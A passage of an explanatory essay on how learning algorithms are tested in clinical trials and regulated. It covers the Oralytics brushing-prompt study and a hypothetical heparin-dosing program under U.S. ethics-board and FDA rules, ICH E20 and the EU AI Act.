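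Those late prompts made up about a quarter of all prompts sent. They could not improve a brushing session that was already over, so they lowered the measured effect. If the other prompts worked equally well, the average effect would be about 26% smaller than with good timing, and the program would need roughly 80% more decisions to detect it. Better information about when people brush could therefore have sped up learning without extra risk.

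The team had planned a second phase of Oralytics, a randomised controlled trial, for spring 2025. Gullapalli and colleagues describe what appears to be that trial, which was still running in 2026. Each person takes part for up to 135 days. The design no longer tries to learn whether to send a prompt. Each one in the treatment group has a fixed 50% chance, and a program learns only when to schedule it:

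prompt time = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty

Suppose α is 1 and the program expects someone to brush at 8:30, give or take an hour. It schedules the prompt for 7:30. If the person turns out to brush at a regular time and the uncertainty shrinks to 20 minutes, the prompt moves to 8:10.

Twenty people had finished by 20 April 2026. The learned time fell within the three hours before they brushed in 58.8% of their brushing sessions, compared with 48.8% for the times they had provided. The method may not help people with irregular habits at all. These early results cover only timing, so they don't show that anyone brushed better.

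The timing program learns online, but from when people brush rather than from rewards, so it is not reinforcement learning in the sense used here. Patients are still part of an experiment twice a day, because each prompt has a 50% chance of being sent. That probability gives the researchers the most precise estimate of a prompt's effect, but it means that the people whom prompts help most are not sent more of them.

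### What counts as harm

Trella and colleagues describe how a program like this could hurt people. Too many prompts can interrupt their day, burden them, and lead them to ignore messages and eventually drop out. Too few can deprive them of help. The app could also drain the phone's battery or fill its storage.

The trial limited these harms mostly by counting prompts. The upper bound held the average to 112 prompts per person, the reward penalised heavy use, and an alarm went off if someone received the maximum of 14 prompts in a week. At the upper bound, that would happen by chance in about 4% of weeks. But a count is a poor substitute for asking people whether the prompts bother them. One person may be glad of ten prompts a week while another finds three annoying, yet under the penalty the first would count as the one at risk.

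Neither the monitoring paper nor the main account of the algorithm reports how many people felt annoyed, began to ignore prompts or dropped out. Gullapalli and colleagues excluded ten participants because faulty synchronisation had sent them prompts outside their 70 days. Dropping out would have been hard to see in the data, because staff texted anyone who hadn't opened the app for five days, phoned them if that didn't work, and paid participants to attend a meeting after 30 days.

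The pilot study gave a hint that prompts might backfire. In the fitted models, a morning prompt led to an average of 57 fewer seconds of good brushing for people who had not opened the app the day before, given middling values for recent brushing and prompts. The designers set the program's starting estimate of this effect to zero because they reasoned that a prompt should either help or do nothing. They may well have been right, since the pilot had only nine participants and its estimate was very noisy. The program could still have learned a negative effect during the trial. But the simulations used to judge it afterwards excluded negative effects, so they could not show what would happen if prompts made some people brush less.

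The randomisation could help answer this, because some people get many prompts in a week by chance and others get few, and researchers can compare how the two groups respond the week after. If the app also occasionally asked people whether the messages bothered them, the same comparison would show how much annoyance each extra prompt causes.

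## What ethics boards and regulators require of an algorithm that learns

No American rule forbids a program to learn from the patients it treats, and the Oralytics program, which sends messages about brushing, did so for ten months. But a program that controls a drug needs more approvals. In a hypothetical proposal, a pump gives heparin to 240 hospital patients with clots. Doctors dose half of them as usual. For the other 120, a program chooses a dose every six hours for three days, after each blood test. It updates its policy after every 20 patients, so the trial uses six versions. In one out of ten decisions, the program explores by choosing a dose one level above or below the dose that looks best.

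### The ethics board's test

Ethics boards follow two sets of federal rules, one for research that federal agencies conduct or fund and one for studies of products that the FDA regulates. Penn IRB's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023) lists the criteria common to both. Researchers must minimise risks by using procedures that are "consistent with sound research design" and don't expose people to unnecessary danger. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits for the participants and to the importance of the knowledge the study should produce.

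The board counts only the risks and benefits of the research itself. Heparin can cause bleeding whoever chooses the dose, so the relevant risk is the extra bleeding the program causes. The program would give the 120 patients 1,440 doses, of which about 144 would be exploratory. If each exploratory dose raised the risk of a serious bleed by 0.2 percentage points, the trial would cause about 0.3 extra bleeds on average. A board could reasonably accept that for a better dosing policy. But the 0.2 is a guess, and the board would want evidence for it from records or simulations.

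The first criterion also limits exploration to what the trial needs. If hospital records already show what happens at the neighbouring doses, the board can tell the team to use those records. A trial can also fail this criterion by exploring too little to answer its question, because it then exposes people to risk for nothing.

The first 20 patients get the exploratory doses but finish treatment before the program's first update. The criteria allow this because knowledge counts in the trial's favour even when it helps only later patients. But the team can't present the program's learning as a benefit to those 20.

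### Consenting to a policy that will change

Under the federal consent rules, researchers must describe the procedures, say which are experimental and explain the foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, they must also warn that there may be risks nobody can yet foresee, and promise to tell participants about important new findings that might change their minds about staying in the study.

These rules don't mention algorithms that change. The natural reading is that patients consent to the whole procedure, including updates, rather than to one version of the policy. The consent form would have to state that earlier patients' results affect the doses and that the program picks some doses partly to learn.

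The 101st patient, who gets the sixth version, could then sign the same consent form as the first patient, unless the risks now look different. If five of the first 100 patients had serious bleeds and the form calls such bleeds rare, the team would have to revise the form and get the board's approval for the new wording.

Informing a patient would be harder if the policy changed halfway through their treatment. The team could avoid this by keeping each patient on the version they started with. This would barely slow learning here, because treatment lasts only three days.

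### Approval to test the device

The FDA's device rules depend on how much harm a device could do. A study is of *significant risk* if the device could seriously endanger a participant's health and is, for example, an implant or important in treating disease. A pump that chooses heparin doses would almost certainly qualify. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, must then apply to the FDA for an *investigational device exemption*, which allows a study of a device not yet approved for sale. The study may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, but it also needs the ethics board's approval. A study of a lower-risk device needs only the board's approval, and the sponsor follows lighter rules. A new drug, or a riskier use of an old one, could also bring in the separate rules for drug trials.

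Once the trial is running, the approval needed depends on what changes:

| Change | Approval |
|---|---|
| The program updates its policy by the procedure in the approved plan | Probably none |
| Engineers widen the range of doses | FDA and ethics board, in advance |
| Engineers make a small repair that doesn't significantly change the design or how the device works | Ethics board in advance, and notice to the FDA within five working days |
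| Doctors depart from the plan to protect a patient in an emergency | None in advance, but a report within five working days |

The first row includes "probably" because the device-trial rules don't specify when an updated policy becomes a new device. If the approved plan includes the update procedure, a policy updated by that procedure should not count as a change to the plan. A sensible team would settle this with the FDA before enrolling anyone and agree on a dose range that no update could widen.

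### The committee that can recommend stopping

An *independent data monitoring committee* reviews a trial's results during the trial. The FDA's regulations require one only for certain emergency research without consent. For other trials, the ethics board decides whether the safety monitoring plans are adequate, and a board would be unlikely to approve the heparin pump without such a committee. If the committee recommends stopping a trial, the sponsor normally decides whether to do so, although the ethics board can suspend its approval and the FDA can withdraw its own.

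The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, describes how such a committee should work in a trial that changes as results come in. At least one member should be a statistician who knows the methods. Only the committee and a separate statistical group should see the results by treatment, so that the sponsor's hopes don't influence how it runs the trial. This is difficult with a learning program because engineers who inspect the latest policy can see which doses did well.

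Learning also makes it harder to set a threshold for stopping. Suppose 5% of patients have a serious bleed under ordinary care, and the committee halts the trial if three of the 20 patients on any version have one. Even if every version is as safe as ordinary care, chance alone would trigger the rule in 38% of trials. Raising the threshold to four bleeds cuts the false alarms to 9%, but a version that tripled the risk to 15% would then trigger the rule only 35% of the time, down from 60%. The committee would also need other evidence, such as overly long clotting times, which would show up sooner and in more patients than bleeds.

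### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA called an algorithm *locked* if it gives the same result whenever it gets the same input and does not change with use. An *adaptive* algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The medical AI that the FDA had allowed on the market by then was typically locked. The agency normally reviews a particular version of a device, and the maker has to apply again before making a significant change. National Law Review points out that this system fits poorly with software that keeps modifying itself.

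A locked algorithm can still personalise treatment, as the propofol and insulin programs did. The definition is less clear for a fixed policy that makes some choices at random, because such a policy doesn't learn but can give different results for the same input.

The 2019 paper also introduced the *predetermined change control plan*, which lets a maker get approval for future changes along with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. In a webinar on that guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff described the three parts of a plan. For the heparin pump they might look like this:

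1. **Description of the changes.** The maker will retrain the policy every month on new patients, without changing the range of doses.
2. **Protocol for making them.** A new version must keep test patients' clotting times in the target range at least as often as the current one, and exceed the range no more often.
3. **Assessment of their impact.** Retraining might improve the average but make dosing worse for patients with kidney disease, so the maker will test that group separately.

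The plans are optional, but a maker that follows an authorised one does not have to apply again for each change. If a new version fails the agreed test, or the maker wants a change that isn't in the plan, the usual rules apply, and in most cases they require a new application.

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), does not rule out continuous learning. According to Healthcare Dive, makers should state whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same on all devices or vary to suit local conditions, as they would in a pump that learned separately for each patient. But the guidance does not give general approval to any kind of learning. The changes must be specific enough to test, and FDA reviewers judge each plan individually.

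Frequent updates make that testing harder. Suppose the test passes 5% of harmful updates. If the learning process produces 20 harmful updates over the pump's life, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A program that updated after every patient would therefore need a stricter test than one that updated once a year, or a quick way to return to an earlier version.

The guidance covers applications to sell a device, so a change control plan would not authorise the heparin pump to learn during its trial. The approved trial plan would have to authorise that.

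### The draft guideline on adaptive trials

E20 comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. It mainly covers confirmatory trials, which are late trials meant to prove that a treatment works. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes to a trial based on results as they accumulate. The heparin program's scheduled updates would arguably meet that definition, but an engineer's improvised correction would not, because it isn't planned.

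The draft permits such changes if the sponsor justifies them, but says confirmatory trials should generally keep them few and simple. One reason is that standard statistics can mislead. For example, if a trial adjusts its size according to early results, an analysis that ignores the adjustment can more than double the chance of a false positive.

Trials that send more patients to the treatment that is ahead can also give misleading results if the type of patient changes during the trial, a problem critics raised about the early ECMO trials. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but 50% of the first 100 patients recover and 70% of the next 100, because the later patients are less ill. The first 100 are split evenly, and then 80 of the next 100 get treatment A because it happened to be slightly ahead. A would end with about 81 recoveries among 130 patients (62%) and B with 39 among 70 (56%).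 Comparing the treatments within each period removes this false advantage but loses some precision, because so few of the later patients got B.

The draft accepts this kind of randomisation if the sponsor deals with such trends. It discourages the original play-the-winner rule, which assigned treatments with no randomisation. The heparin trial avoids the problem of trends by splitting patients evenly between the program and the doctors throughout.

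Drug companies and European industry groups objected to having to justify adaptive designs at all, arguing that the draft ICH E20 guideline seems to require more justification for an adaptive trial than for a fixed one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). That seems a fair description of the draft, but an adaptive trial's greater risk of a misleading result is a good reason for some of the extra work.

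ICH members endorsed the E20 draft on 25 June 2025, and the European Union took comments until 30 November. At its June 2026 meeting, ICH adopted an annex on good clinical practice and reported progress on other guidelines, but not on E20 (Eglovitch, 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*). At its November meeting in Prague, it adopted a guideline on stability testing "among other things", according to GMP Publishing's *ICH* news page, which doesn't mention E20, so there is no sign yet of a final version. A final version would still be guidance, and the FDA lets sponsors use another approach if it satisfies the law.

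### Europe's rules for AI that learns after sale

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Makers of such systems normally need a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, however, changes that the maker specified in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exception resembles the American change control plan.

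The Act also requires makers to reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs. The heparin pump could develop one if two chance bleeds led it to abandon a good dose and so stop collecting data on it.

Europe's medical device law has its own requirements for approving changes, so complying with the AI Act isn't enough. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices were originally set to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. A month later, it proposed revising the device law to remove medical devices from the direct scope of those requirements.

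### The proposed American pilot

In April 2026 the FDA asked for advice on a pilot programme to test whether AI can speed up early trials and improve the decisions made in them. *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) lists dose escalation, safety monitoring and adaptive designs among the possible uses. The agency also asked how to measure AI's effect on adverse events, and whether to compare the pilot's trials with past trials, current trials that don't use AI, or simulations.

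These are sensible questions, but the notice does not make clear whether a program could update its policy from participants' results. Its description would cover both software that finds suitable volunteers and software that chooses their doses. The heparin pump might not qualify anyway, because the FDA plans to recruit sponsors through its drug, biologics and cancer centres, and the notice does not mention its device centre.

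The FDA extended its original 29 May deadline for comments. Companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the pilot's objectives, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. They also wanted a governance structure with specific goals and measures, and suggested aligning the pilot with the thinking of other regulators.

### Whether the rules cost patients better treatment

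The case for these rules is that they protect participants from untested changes and make it clear what a trial has tested. Suppose none of the 120 patients on the heparin program has a serious bleed. If they all had the same fixed policy, the 95% upper bound used earlier would put the risk at no more than 2.5%. If only the last 20 had the version the maker wants to sell, the bound for that version would be 14%. Results from the other 100 patients still help if the versions are similar, but someone would have to show that they are.

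The objection to a fixed policy is that it treats patients less well than it could. Suppose the first version keeps 60% of patients in the target range and each update adds two percentage points, so that the sixth version reaches 70%. Over the whole trial, learning would put 78 of the 120 patients in range instead of 72. The loss would be much larger after sale, since among 10,000 later patients the first version would leave 1,000 more out of range than the sixth.

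Instead of selling the first version, the team could let the program learn in an early trial, freeze the sixth version and test that in a confirmatory trial. This fits the stepwise development that E20 recommends, and it turns most of the loss into a delay. The objection is stronger for people the trials left out, such as patients with severe kidney disease. A change control plan could shorten their wait for a better policy, but only if the maker foresaw the problem.

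Researchers in this field are often more cautious than the rules require. The heparin team needs approval to start or to widen the dose range, but it may propose exploratory doses and scheduled updates, although it would have to write a longer application and answer harder questions. Moore and colleagues kept the propofol policy fixed partly because they expected easier approval, and they cite no rule that required it. The effect of such caution is difficult to measure because trials that researchers never propose don't appear in counts of refused applications.
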